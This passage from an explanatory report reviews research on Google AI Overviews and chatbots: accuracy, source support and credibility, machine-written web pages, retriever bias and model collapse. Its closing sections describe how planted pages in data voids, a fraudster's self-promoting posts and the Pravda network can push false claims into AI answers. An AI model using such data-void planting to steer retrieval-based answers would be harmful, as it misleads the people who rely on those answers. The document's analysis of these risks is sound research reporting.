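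Oumi's larger sample of 1,609 questions is a better guide to Gemini 3. In that sample, 91% of Overviews were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The linked passages supported 67% of claims. Webb calls the rest hallucinations, which goes too far because an unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi also checked claims only against each page's title, address and the passages highlighted by the links, so a claim could count as unsupported even if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have used more of the page.

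### Google's objections

*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) quotes Google as saying that Oumi's study "has serious holes". Google objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, that SimpleQA is old and full of errors, and that its questions don't reflect what people search for.

The objection to AI grading matters less for the accuracy figures than for the support figures. A model can easily compare a year in an Overview with the year in an answer key, but judging whether a passage supports a sentence is harder. Oumi checked HallOumi's judgements on 25 correct Overviews by hand and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives, but the sample was small. AI grading is also common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Overviews on medical questions, used GPT-4.1 to grade answers against criteria that physicians had written.

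Google prefers a version of SimpleQA that it checked for errors itself, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. This suggests that mistakes in the answer key don't explain the whole error rate, but three points would be a third of the 9% rate.

Google has a stronger case when it says that the questions are unusual. OpenAI kept only questions that had caused GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to give false answers. It also designed the test for models without web access, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out. Everyday searches, such as how long to boil an egg, are often much easier, so their error rate may be well below 9%.

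But SimpleQA also leaves out some kinds of question that are harder to answer correctly. It can't include breaking news, because it is made of facts that never change. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The answer in the Overview was that there were no credible reports of his death, and directly below it was a Daily Mail article about the death. SimpleQA also can't include questions such as why a town closed its pool, because people who know all the documents may still disagree about the answer.

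Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point about unusual questions was "somewhat valid". He also defended outside testing as a way to avoid conflicts of interest. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said that Google disputes Oumi's figures but has not published comprehensive, independently verified figures of its own. Google has published a test of Gemini 3 working alone, in which 28% of the model's information was incorrect. Google says Overviews do better because they draw on search results. Oumi's lower figure of 9% is consistent with that explanation, although the two tests may not have used the same questions.

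A more basic limit, as The Decoder notes, is that Oumi didn't test whether people would have found more correct answers in the ordinary search results. Someone who looked up the Marley museum that way might have opened the same Wikipedia page, which gave two dates. She might have noticed both and looked further, or she might have taken the first one. A fair comparison would give the same questions to people with and without Overviews and count how many in each group got the right answer.

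Google has also changed the system since the test. It launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026. Southern reported that it began using a newer model for the hardest questions in AI Overviews in November. Neither of Oumi's rounds covers these models.

### Do the links support the claims?

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States, in 19 categories, every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026. A program ran each search in a fresh browser with no search history. It made 55,393 searches, received 7,583 Overviews, and saved each Overview with the text of the pages it linked to.

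A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compared each claim with the full text of the linked pages. It found support for 89.0% of the claims and no support for 11.0%. For 7.0% of all claims, none of the retrieved text mentioned the point. For example, one Overview stated that the company AXS was selling tickets for the Coachella festival, but the linked pages named other sellers. For another 4.1%, the evidence conflicted with the claim. Usually a linked page contradicted the claim outright. One Overview stated that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would only loop around it. In the other cases, the linked pages contradicted each other.

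Xu and colleagues could check 7,491 of the Overviews and found 10,816 unsupported claims in them, or about 1.4 per Overview out of an average of 13 claims. Of these Overviews, 41.9% had no unsupported claims, and the rest had about 2.5 each. A reader who checks a single claim will therefore usually find support for it, even though more than half of the Overviews contain at least one claim that the linked pages don't back up.

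Unsupported claims were less common on some of the subjects where errors matter most, at about 5% for health and 6% for politics. But the study measured only whether the linked pages supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. The false claim that Jake Paul had won would have counted as supported if the program had been able to read the satirical post and no other linked page had contradicted it.

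Two people reviewed 100 of Grok's judgements, 20 from each of the five categories it used, and agreed with 98. In the other two, Grok had rated the Overview too favourably. Twenty judgements per category are too few to rule out a modest error rate, but they give no sign that Grok rated Overviews too harshly. Grok also missed about one fact in six when it split a sample of 100 Overviews into claims, so it is unknown whether the links supported those facts.

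The 11.0% figure is probably too high, mainly because the program did not read social media and video pages, including those on Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. More than half of the unsupported claims came from Overviews that linked to at least one such page. If those pages supported all of those claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is generous because a Facebook post can supply a missing fact but can't remove a contradiction with another linked page. Weather searches also inflated the rate. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, and the numbers had often changed by the time the program read the linked weather page.

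Even so, 11% is much lower than the 33% that Oumi found for Gemini 3. Both studies could be right, because Oumi used obscure questions and compared claims with highlighted passages, while Xu and colleagues used popular searches and compared claims with whole pages. The lower figure is more relevant to readers who are willing to read the whole linked page, while Oumi's method is closer to how people check an answer if they read only the highlighted passage.

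The answers examined in both studies can also change from one search to the next. When Xu and colleagues repeated a search on a later day and again received an Overview, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links in 0.24%. The Times reported that Google may give a correct answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart. A reader who returns to check an Overview may therefore find different text and sources.

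### How often does an AI Overview appear?

The share of searches for which Google shows an AI Overview, called the activation rate, depends heavily on what people search for and how they word it. Grossman and colleagues tested 11,500 queries in December 2025, including 5,000 that ordinary users had typed into a search engine. They also tested separate sets of trending searches and questions about politicians.

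| Searches | Study | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Trending searches | Xu and colleagues | 13.7% |
| Trending searches worded as questions | Xu and colleagues | 64.7% |
| Trending searches about politics | Xu and colleagues | 7.5% |
| Trending searches | Grossman and colleagues | 8.1% |
| Ordinary users' queries | Grossman and colleagues | 51.5% |
| Shopping keywords | Grossman and colleagues | 17.4% |
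| Requests for explanations, taken from Reddit | Grossman and colleagues | 94.6% |
| Questions about named politicians | Grossman and colleagues | 93.8% |

The low rates for trending searches partly reflect their subjects. Half of the searches in the study by Xu and colleagues were about sports, and many were only two words long. Some also recurred from day to day, and counting each distinct query once raises the rate from 13.7% to 16.0%. Google also tends to show fewer Overviews while a story is new. Grossman and colleagues found them for 4.8% of queries that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% of older ones.

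The wording of a search strongly affects whether Google shows an AI Overview. In the 2026 data, one appeared for 84% of searches that began with "how" and 73% of those that began with "why", but for only 9.5% of searches that were not questions. Someone who types "why did the pool close" is therefore much more likely to get an AI answer than a reporter who types the pool's name and "council minutes". Xu and colleagues suggest that people with less experience of searching may see more AI answers for this reason.

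The two studies' results on politics may differ because they used different kinds of queries. Xu and colleagues read their 7.5% as a sign that Google holds Overviews back on sensitive subjects, while Grossman and colleagues found them for 93.8% of political queries. Grossman and colleagues used the same wording each time to ask what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last elections, was known for. These are full questions about people's careers, and the answers rarely change overnight. Trending political searches are often about that day's news.

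Differences in wording and timing could explain most of the conflict. Google also shows Overviews for trending political searches at a rate not far below the 9.5% for all trending searches that aren't questions, which weakens the case that it avoids politics as such. Grossman and colleagues also found that Overviews were common for debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, and that a third of those Overviews opened by taking a side.

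### How many wrong answers an hour?

The Times combined Oumi's error rate with Google's search volume and concluded that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Sims gave a far lower figure of tens of millions a day.

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and shows an AI Overview on only some of them. If 9% of AI Overviews were wrong, there would be about 7 million wrong answers an hour at the 13.7% activation rate for trending searches, and about 26 million at the 51.5% rate for ordinary users' queries. If every search showed an AI Overview, there would be about 51 million.

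The higher activation rate is probably closer to everyday use, because most searches aren't about the day's biggest stories. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives up to 225 billion false summaries a year, which is consistent with Overviews appearing on half of all searches.

The error rate is the weaker part of the calculation, because the 9% comes from questions that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. If Overviews were wrong on 3% of everyday searches, the estimate would fall from 26 million wrong answers an hour to about 9 million. Nobody has measured the everyday rate, so "millions an hour" is a reasonable estimate and "tens of millions" is possible. The total also gives equal weight to a museum's opening date that is off by a year and a wrong dose of medicine.

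### News questions put to chatbots

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test news answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). The EBU considered including Google's AI Overviews but left them out because Google often showed none for the study's questions.

In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked AI assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, including some with no direct sources. Accuracy problems affected 20%, and 14% lacked context.

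Gemini did worst by far, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants. Nearly all of the difference came from sourcing. When the journalists rated only factual accuracy, they found significant problems in about 14% of Gemini's answers, compared with 16% to 20% for the others. However, Gemini misquoted people more often than the others did.

The results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the Myanmar death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, whereas Google avoids some errors on fast-moving news by showing no Overview.

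The study has two weaknesses. Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would add this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison between them fairer, but journalists could still have judged all of them too harshly.

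By the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier, similar test to 37% in this one. The study tested ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced with GPT-5 as the default by October 2025, and Gemini running Gemini 2.5 Flash, which predates the Gemini 3 models. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*.

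## Do AI answers use better or worse sources than the result list?

A page can support an AI answer and still be a poor source, as the satirical post about Jake Paul was. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether AI answers use better or worse sources than the result list. This seems to be mostly because they compared AI Overviews with different things.

### Different pages for the same question

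Grossman and colleagues sent their 11,500 queries to Google on 7 and 8 December 2025, simulating a phone in Newark, New Jersey. They saved each AI Overview and the first page of ordinary results. They also sent the queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search switched on. They then compared the links for the 7,439 queries where all three gave sources.

They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct pages across the two. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. Suppose an AI Overview about the swimming pool links to the newspaper, the council, a forum and a video, while the result list has the newspaper, the council, the court and the county archive. Two pages appear in both lists and there are six distinct pages, so the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Scores can look surprisingly low, as in this example,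 where the lists share half their pages but score only a third.

AI Overviews and the result list each had about nine links and shared roughly three of them per query, an average similarity of 0.18. Similarity was lowest for shopping keywords (0.08) and highest for debate questions (0.24). The links in AI Overviews were less similar to those in Gemini's answers (0.11) than to those in the result list, although Google makes both AI products.

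Chance explains only a small part of the difference. When the researchers ran two identical searches at the same time, the two AI Overviews had a similarity of 0.66 and the two result lists had a similarity of 0.78.

AI Overviews were also more sensitive to wording than ordinary results. The researchers made small edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or removing a question mark. They compared the links using rank-biased overlap, which also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to links near the top. For AI Overviews, the overlap was 0.69 when an identical query was run twice and 0.49 when the wording was edited. For ordinary results, the figures were 0.86 and 0.74. When the links changed more, the text of the answer usually did too. Two neighbours who ask about the pool in almost the same words may therefore get different answers drawn from different documents.

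Low overlap doesn't show that the AI answer has worse sources. Google's ordinary results overlapped less with Bing's (0.14) than with Google's AI Overviews (0.23), but that doesn't make either search engine unreliable.

The overlap also depends on whether researchers count pages or whole sites, and how far down the results they look. Xu and colleagues counted sites and found that, on average, 41.4% of those cited in an AI Overview were among the top ten results for the same search, and 70.2% were somewhere on the first page. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared the 100 sites that each of Google's two products used most across 11,000 queries and found a 68% overlap. The two products seem to rely on many of the same large sites overall but often choose different ones for a particular question. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared the sites used by other AI answer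 engines with Google's top ten, query by query, and also found low overlap.

Google probably finds many of the cited sites that are missing from the first page of results by running extra searches. In the data from Xu and colleagues, the missing sites were slightly more credible on average than the cited sites on the first page, and only 3.4% of the links to them led to user-generated content, such as social media posts. This gives some support to Stein's claim that the extra searches lead people to sites they might not have discovered otherwise.

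### Popular and official sites

Grossman and colleagues found that the 1,000 most popular websites received 37.8% of the links in ordinary results and 36.5% of those in AI Overviews. The gap was much wider for the first link, which went to one of these sites in 52.7% of result lists and 40.0% of AI Overviews. AI Overviews were less likely to cite government and educational institutions and more likely to cite Google's own sites, including YouTube. AI Overviews were not significantly more likely to cite sites with security threats, so the less popular sites weren't necessarily disreputable.

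For questions about politicians, AI Overviews linked less often to government sites such as congress.gov and more often to the New York Times, Politico and the Associated Press. These news outlets are reputable, but the official record is a better source than a news report for a reader who wants to check how a senator voted.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found a different pattern in *The Rise of AI Search*. They ran 11,372 English-language queries in seven countries in autumn 2024, and again in 243 countries and territories between August and November 2025. AI Overviews linked to the top 1,000 sites more often than ordinary results did, and to obscure sites less often. The researchers used a different popularity ranking, and a gap as small as 1.3 percentage points could easily reverse with another ranking or set of queries. Huang and colleagues found that government and institutional sites had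 roughly equal shares of the links in both products, at about 7% to 9%. The evidence that AI Overviews neglect popular or official sites in general is therefore weak, though the difference in the first link is large enough to take seriously.

### Are the cited sites more credible?

Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 by combining several sets of ratings by experts and members of the public. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the links on the same first pages of results. AI Overviews had the higher average in all 19 subject categories, although the difference was not statistically significant in three small ones.

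Social media explains much of this gap. The researchers counted every link on the first page, about 32 per search, and half of them led to user-generated content, compared with 14% of the links in AI Overviews. Huang and colleagues, who counted the nine or ten ordinary results, found a smaller difference in the same direction. Social media and forums made up 8.5% of the links in AI Overviews and 13.4% of ordinary results.

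Aral and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news sites, and found that AI Overviews cited significantly more low-credibility sites and fewer high-credibility ones than ordinary results did. But with 2.8 million search results, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. Grossman and colleagues used the same ratings for their questions about politicians and found that 11.4% of the rated links in AI Overviews went to sites of medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary results.

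*Does the Citation Matter?* also found slightly worse sources in AI Overviews. The audit put 3,610 health questions to Google in September 2026 and rated individual pages rather than whole sites. Pages cited in AI Overviews scored lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six criteria. The largest difference was in whether the page came from a qualified author or a recognised institution, but even that was small. AI Overviews cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often, and sources such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service less often.

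| Study | Searches | Compared with | Sources in AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending, March to April 2026 | All first-page links | More credible |
| Xu and colleagues | The same | Top one to three links | Slightly less credible |
| Aral and colleagues | Mixed, 2024 and 2025 | First page of ordinary results | Less credible |
| Grossman and colleagues | Politicians, December 2025 | First page of ordinary results | Very slightly less credible |
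| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Health, September 2026 | Top five ordinary results | Slightly less credible |

### Why the findings conflict

The subject of the searches doesn't explain the conflict, because Xu and colleagues also found more credible sources in AI Overviews for politics and health, where other researchers found slightly worse ones. The form of the query may matter more, since the trending searches were mostly short keywords and the questions about politicians and health were mostly full sentences.

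The choice of ratings explains at most part of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, and AI Overviews still came out ahead, by 0.696 to 0.590. But Aral and colleagues combined that organisation's medium and low classes into one "low" class. If AI Overviews replace some very bad sites with mediocre ones, they improve on a continuous scale, but the two-class count doesn't change. If they also replace some good sites with mediocre ones, they can look better on the continuous scale and worse on the two-class count. Only about a fifth of the sites in Aral and colleagues' data had a rating.

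Two further sets of ratings suggest that social media affects the comparison more than the choice of scale does. The lead of AI Overviews shrank to 0.013 with one set, and the result list led by a statistically insignificant 0.007 with the other. These ratings covered a different selection of sites, on which AI Overviews led by less than 0.01 even with the original score. The most likely explanation is that this selection left out most links to social platforms, and that the remaining sites were about equally credible in both products.

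Timing may also have mattered. Google upgraded AI Overviews to Gemini 3 in January 2026, after Aral and Grossman had collected their data and before Xu and colleagues began. But the health audit found slightly worse sources in September 2026, so the newer model can't be the whole explanation.

The findings most likely differ because the studies compared AI Overviews with different sets of links. When Xu and colleagues used only the top one, two or three links on the page, the result list scored higher. It also scored higher, by 0.744 to 0.728, when they gave each link half the weight of the one above it. This fits the health audit, which used the top five results. For someone who would have opened one of the first few results, the sources in an AI Overview are therefore about as credible, or slightly less so. They are clearly better than a random link from the whole page, but few people choose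 links at random.

A single study could settle most of this. It would run ordinary, trending, political and historical queries at the same moment, each as keywords and as a full question, and save both the AI Overview and the complete result page. People who did not know where a page came from would then rate it for accuracy, authorship and closeness to the original documents. Human raters are important because existing ratings often leave out councils and archives. The researchers would compare the AI Overview's links with the top three results, the top ten and the whole page, and repeat the study after each major change of model.

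### Sites that block Google's AI crawler

Publishers also influence which sources AI answers use. A website can tell Google not to use its pages to train future Gemini models or as sources for Gemini's answers by adding a rule for Google-Extended to its robots.txt file. According to Google, the rule doesn't affect the site's ranking in search or AI Overviews' access to its pages.

Google appears to respect the Google-Extended rule in Gemini. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and Nature, although each appeared for at least 20 queries in both ordinary results and AI Overviews. All 21 blocked Google-Extended.

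More surprisingly, AI Overviews also cited blocking sites less often than ordinary results did, even after the researchers accounted for each site's popularity and subject. They did not establish why. Google's systems might use the rule in a way the company hasn't described. But publishers that block AI crawlers may also be more likely to have paywalls or to limit the extracts Google can show, and either could make their pages less useful to the model. Researchers could separate these explanations by tracking sites before and after they add the rule.

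Reputable news sites are much more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, as classified by Media Bias/Fact Check. At least one AI crawler was blocked by 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites blocked Google-Extended, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites.

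Gemini therefore cannot use nearly half of the reputable news sites, while almost all of the misinformation sites remain available to it. This may help explain why 15.0% of its rated links about politicians went to sites of medium or low credibility, a higher share than in AI Overviews or ordinary results. Gemini also relied more on Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans, and on Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. AI Overviews should be less affected because Google can still use the sites that block Gemini when it generates them. Publishers have good reasons to refuse unpaid use of their work, but their refusals make AI answers more dependent on weaker sources.

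### Better sources would not be enough

Many claims in AI answers might still lack support even if every link led to an excellent site. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites and the share of supported claims were largely independent, though their scores rate whole sites rather than single pages. The result makes sense because an answer can misstate a good source, as the AI Overview did when it contradicted the correct source on Artemis II. An answer can also make a claim that none of the linked pages mentions, and linking to a better page doesn't help unless that page covers the claim.

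In the health audit, too, AI Overviews whose links backed more of their claims did not score better on the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without sources scored about the same (40.4% of the available points) as those with sources (39.2%). One possible reason is that the model relies mainly on what it learned in training. Another is that the software writes the answer first and then looks for matching pages, in which case the links reveal little about where the answer came from.

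Better sources would still prevent errors like the advice to eat rocks, and they would give readers who follow the links something worth reading.

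## Can machine-written or planted pages get into the answers?

AI answers cite some pages written by language models and far fewer planted by people who deliberately spread false claims. Planted pages matter most on obscure subjects, where a single page can determine the answer.

### Machine-written pages among the sources

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) took 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment that people had asked other AI systems, and put them to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A program typed each question into each product's ordinary web page and collected the links from the answer. The four products cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. They ran this text through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text.

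Pangram classed about 16% of the pages as machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT still cited nearly as many machine-written pages as Gemini, because it gave about twice as many links per answer.

The true share is probably higher than 16%. Allaham and Diakopoulos first tested Pangram on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 texts written by recent models, and it made no mistakes. They then tested it on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had reported as AI-written. Pangram missed 31.4% of these, assuming all of them were AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%.

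A machine-written page can be accurate, and the audit didn't check whether these were. Some came from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, where a scientist may have used a model to improve her English. Another 28 came from Factually, a site that calls itself an AI-powered research tool and says on its homepage that accuracy is hard. Readers usually can't tell which kind of page they have opened. The researchers looked for a notice about AI use on 200 of the pages Pangram had flagged and found none.

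Most of the machine-written pages came from sites that the products rarely cited. The 25 most cited sites, which include Wikipedia and several government sites, supplied only 2.9% of those pages. The audit didn't cover Google's AI Overviews or compare the answers with ordinary search results.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

The share of machine-written pages in AI answers means little unless we know how common such pages are on the web. Four recent studies give very different figures, partly because they counted different things.

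The most careful estimate is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the errors of two detection programs. They measured false alarms by counting how often the programs flagged pages from before 2022, when hardly any machine-written text was online, and measured misses using texts of known origin. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, used the same archive and main detector, a free version of Pangram. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new pages from the Internet Archive. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites, counting only those where a model had written most of the text.

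| Study | Pages or sites | Date | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
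| He and Govindan | New English sites | Early 2026 | 20.9% |

Both figures for newer pages are 35%, but neither reliably measures what people publish now. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date that a program can read, according to Pew Research Center's account of its method, and these pages may not be typical.

The gap between 10% and 32.8% for English pages is harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the machine-written text that their detectors missed, and Bestvater and colleagues at Pew did not. The Pew team also seems to have used a stricter detector setting, since it found signs of AI in about 1% of older pages, while the same detector flagged 4.5% of older English pages in the other study. A stricter setting raises fewer false alarms but misses more machine-written text. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text,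 such as login pages, and the Pew team mentions no such rule. Until someone applies both methods to the same pages, the best available estimate is between a tenth and a third.

The 16% in the audit falls inside this range, so it doesn't show whether AI answers favour machine-written pages or avoid them.

Both Common Crawl studies found much less machine-written text on official sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate 5.8% for .gov addresses and 6.1% for .edu, compared with 29.5% for .com, while Pew found about 1% on both .gov and .edu. People therefore still write most of the official part of the factual record. Visokay and colleagues also cite a study that detected AI use in about 9% of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, with most of that use in small local outlets.

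Dolezal and colleagues compared monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025 and found no significant link between the share of AI text and the share of incorrect statements. With only 33 months to compare, they could have missed a small effect. They also found that AI-written pages were more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were, with an average similarity of 0.070 against 0.053. This is a problem for anyone who checks a claim by comparing sources. If ten websites give the same reason for a swimming pool's closure, a reader may take them for ten independent sources when a model has rewritten one report ten times.

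A web address that once belonged to a reliable organisation can also mislead readers. He and Govindan found that CGS.org, formerly the site of the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies, now hosts generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. In another case, 18 sites that shared an advertising account had published more than 290,000 posts. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

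### Do search systems prefer machine-written text?

Some researchers fear that search software ranks machine-written text above equally good human text. Models would then cite other models more and more often, and human pages would lose readers. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) describes the 2024 experiments that gave rise to this idea, in which retrievers ranked a language model's version of a passage above the human original. A retriever is a program that turns a query and a passage into lists of numbers and scores the passage by how closely the lists match. The usual explanation was that machine-written text is more predictable, and that retrievers score predictable text as more relevant.

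Later tests traced the preference to the way developers train retrievers. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested a retriever called Contriever on scientific claims, using a human and a machine-written version of each passage. Before training on queries with labelled answers, Contriever ranked the right human passage first for 27.7% of queries and its machine-written version first for 22.7%. For a version trained on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with passages that people have marked as relevant, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

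Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on labelled answers favoured machine-written text almost everywhere, and the others were inconsistent. Huang and colleagues suggest that passages people mark as relevant are smoother and slightly more specific than the rest of the collection, as machine-written passages are, so a retriever can learn to reward smoothness instead of relevance. However, predictability was only very weakly correlated with score (about −0.02 to −0.03), and Xion and Nejdl found that it explained rankings hardly better than chance. Training clearly matters, but it is still unclear which feature of the text the retrievers respond to.

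This also means developers can reduce the preference. Huang, Bi and colleagues did so in two ways, by balancing the training examples and by removing the part of each passage's numerical representation that reflects style.

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated the spread of machine-written pages. They took ten pages from Google for each of 1,000 queries and gradually added up to 20 that a small model had written from the originals, with instructions to make them rank well. When machine-written pages made up 67% of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten places. A simple word-matching program put as many of them in the top ten as a language model did, so a bias in trained retrievers towards machine-written text can't be the whole reason. The machine-written pages contained the right answer more often than the originals (67% against 52%),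 so ranking them higher was partly justified. The accuracy of the final answers hardly changed, although most of their sources were machine-written.

Evidence from a real search engine is less alarming. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025 and could classify about 18,000 of the sites in the top 20 results. Of these, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. Their median position was 12, compared with 11 for the other sites, so Bing neither favoured them nor pushed them down much. Results may differ on Google or for other kinds of searches.

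### Do models get worse when they learn from other models?

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made a second feedback loop famous. If developers train each new model on the previous model's output, the models get progressively worse. Researchers call this model collapse.

When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare information disappears first. The reason a small town closed its pool would be lost long before the date of the French Revolution. Suppose one in every 1,000 documents mentions a certain fact, and a model reproduces that proportion perfectly. There is still a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 documents from the model never mentions the fact (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A new model trained only on that sample can't learn the fact, and neither can later models trained only on the new model's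 output. After many generations, the output becomes narrow and repetitive.

The experiment that produces this result replaces all human text with machine-written text, which does not happen on the web. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on machine-written data, but reports that a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. According to *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026), even a small reserve of real data can be enough, and adding new machine-written text to the old data instead of replacing the old data also helps.

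*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a dispute over whether keeping the original data prevents collapse or only delays it. If it only delays collapse, developers would need fresh human text for every generation of models. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% machine-written data can stop a model from improving as it receives more data. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse, since a model that stops improving can still be useful, unlike the models in the original experiments.

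Search products so far show little sign of model collapse. Google's AI Overviews became more accurate in Oumi's test when Gemini 3 replaced Gemini 2, even though the machine-written share of the web was rising quickly. Developers also choose and filter their training data. The risk of model collapse is still a reason to preserve human-written text from before 2022, but collapse doesn't explain the errors in today's answers.

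### Why one page can decide an answer

Planting pages works best in a data void, where few reliable pages exist. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft introduced the term in 2018, when people worried about misleading lists of search results.

Suppose someone with a grudge publishes a page claiming that a councillor took a bribe to close the pool. If the subject were widely reported, the page would compete with hundreds of others, and the model would probably receive several that contradict it. For this pool, it may be the only page that names the town, the year and a reason. The search engine would then rank it first because it closely matches the question, and the model would receive nothing that contradicts it. A confident tone also helps, because a hedged page gives the model less to repeat. The linked page would support the answer, as it did with the advice to eat rocks.

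Robertson and colleagues found that data voids were rare, but they studied only queries that people had shared on social media. Voids may be far more common for questions about small towns and private individuals, because few people have written about these subjects.

### The false football player

A 2026 criminal case shows how planted claims about a person can get into the answers. The FBI alleges that a 35-year-old man from Oregon posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, and that he and an 18-year-old accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports that he described himself as an injured 49ers receiver on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to the court document, search engines and AI "occasionally stated"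 that he was a 49ers player, because of his own posts. He also shared a screenshot of an AI Overview that named him as a wide receiver for the team.

There are plenty of reliable pages about the 49ers, but few people other than this man had written about him. The best evidence against him was his absence from the team's list of players, which a person can check in a minute. Software that looks for pages about a name finds pages that mention it, so it is unlikely to find a list that leaves the name out.

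The charges are still allegations, and the document doesn't say how many women saw a false answer. He aimed his posts at the women and seems to have noticed only later that an AI Overview repeated them, so he may not have set out to influence Google. If so, the case is more worrying in one respect, because it suggests that a false identity can get into an answer without technical skill.

### The Pravda network

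The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to plant false claims on a large scale. It consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers but publish millions of articles a year, so some researchers suspect that they are meant mainly for crawlers, in order to influence language models.

In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network and reported that they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much lower rates. Four chatbots repeated false claims in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the source was disputed.

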